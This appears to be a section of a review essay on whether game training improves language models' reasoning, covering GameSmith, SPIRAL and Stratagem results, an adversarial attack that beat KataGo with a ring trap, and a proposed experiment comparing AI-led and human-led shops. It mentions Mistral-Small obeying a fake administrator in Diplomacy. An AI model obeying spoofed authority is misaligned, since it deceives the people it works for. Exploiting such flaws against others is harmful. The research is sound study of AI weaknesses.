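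Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, added the control that this explanation calls for. They had language models write 26 new games, and a second model rebuilt each game from its description to check that the code matched the rules. A larger model then played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning. In the control, the smaller models imitated the same amount of the larger model's reasoning on problems that were not games. These are average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning:

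| Model | Before | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's three games | GameSmith's games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |

For the first three models, most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, whatever the subject. Training on GameSmith's games gave results two to three points better than training on the other problems. For Mistral-Nemo, the results were almost six points worse, and SPIRAL's games didn't help. Self-play after this stage added 0.3 to 2.8 points.

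The extra gain from GameSmith's games may not reflect strategy either. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain was largest in mathematics, which Li and colleagues attribute to the arithmetic that many of the new games use for scoring. Variety also helped, with the average rising from 59.1 to 63.5 as the number of game families increased from 4 to 23 and the number of recorded games stayed the same.

No outright failure to replicate SPIRAL seems to have been published, but one rerun found less than half the benefit. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. On the eight tests the two studies share, the average rose by 4.4 points instead of 10.5, and about half of the smaller gain came from a single mathematics test. The score on one contest fell from 50% to 45%, though that seems to be a difference of only two questions. *Stratagem* promotes a rival method,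 in which GPT-4 also rewards abstract reasoning that could apply outside the game. That method gained about 10 points in the paper's tests, which suggests that how a model reasons while playing matters more for carry-over than whether it wins.

Whether skill carries over from one game to another also depends on the training method. All the methods tested in *Playpen* (2025) improved play in the games used for training, but only one, a form of training by reward, improved play in new games.

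Every's *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* reports the result closest to ordinary work. After training on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy, Qwen3-235B did more than 10% better at other games, such as the card game Hanabi, and improved on a test of customer support. The writer works for Good Start Labs, which trained the model. The experiment had no control like GameSmith's, so the same amount of training on other conversations might have helped customer support just as much.

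These studies show that game training can improve reasoning, at least in small models. None tested whether such training makes a model better at gaining money, allies or influence.

### How bad play beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo plays Go far better than any person. In 2023, a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave reported training a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the program. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a researcher on the team and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

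KataGo's developers also trained it on positions from the attack. In 2024, some of the same researchers tested this defense and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a network with a different design. Some defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

A program can therefore be superhuman against ordinary opponents and still lose to a much weaker player that has found a flaw in its play. In a milder example from SPIRAL, a model trained on the trading game won 98.6% of its games of Pig Dice, a simple dice game, against Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 1.1% against models trained on tic-tac-toe and poker. General-purpose models have flaws like this too. Mistral-Small, for example, obeyed a fake administrator in Diplomacy.

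This weakens the claim that a superior strategist would be sure to win, but it offers people only limited reassurance. KataGo had been public for more than three years before the team published its attack, and the attacking program could practice against a copy that never changed. People in a real conflict might not have that much time or a chance to practice. Blind spots can also be hard to find, as the Stratego champion discovered against Ataraxos. And people who relied on AI tools to defend them would inherit the tools' blind spots.

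### A contest between firms

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisors, and the other is entirely AI. This could become a real experiment with 200 small online shops, each starting with $20,000 and trading for a year. All the shops would use the same AI tools for short-term work such as pricing, advertising and programming. They would differ only in who chose the long-term strategy, with 50 shops for each kind of leader:

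- an experienced manager, paid according to the shop's results
- a general-purpose model
- the same model after extra training on strategy games
- the same model after an equal amount of extra training on other problems

Human staff would sign the contracts and refuse anything illegal. The experiment would measure each shop's net worth after a year, including what its stock would sell for. If returns within each group had a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, the difference between two groups' average returns would have a standard error of 10 points, so a lead of 20 points would be two standard errors.

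If the model-led shops clearly beat the managers' shops, Barak and Edelman's argument would fail over a one-year horizon, because the managers had the same short-term tools. If the game-trained model outperformed the one trained on other problems, that would show that skill at games carries over to business. Halfway through, the researchers could give half the managers full records of the models' decisions. If those managers then caught up while the others did not, the models would have a weakness like KataGo's.

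A tie would be harder to interpret, because luck might matter more than strategy in shops this small. To check, some managers could run two shops in separate markets. If one manager's two results were no more alike than those of two different managers, strategy would have had too little chance to affect the results, and the experiment would need larger firms or more time.
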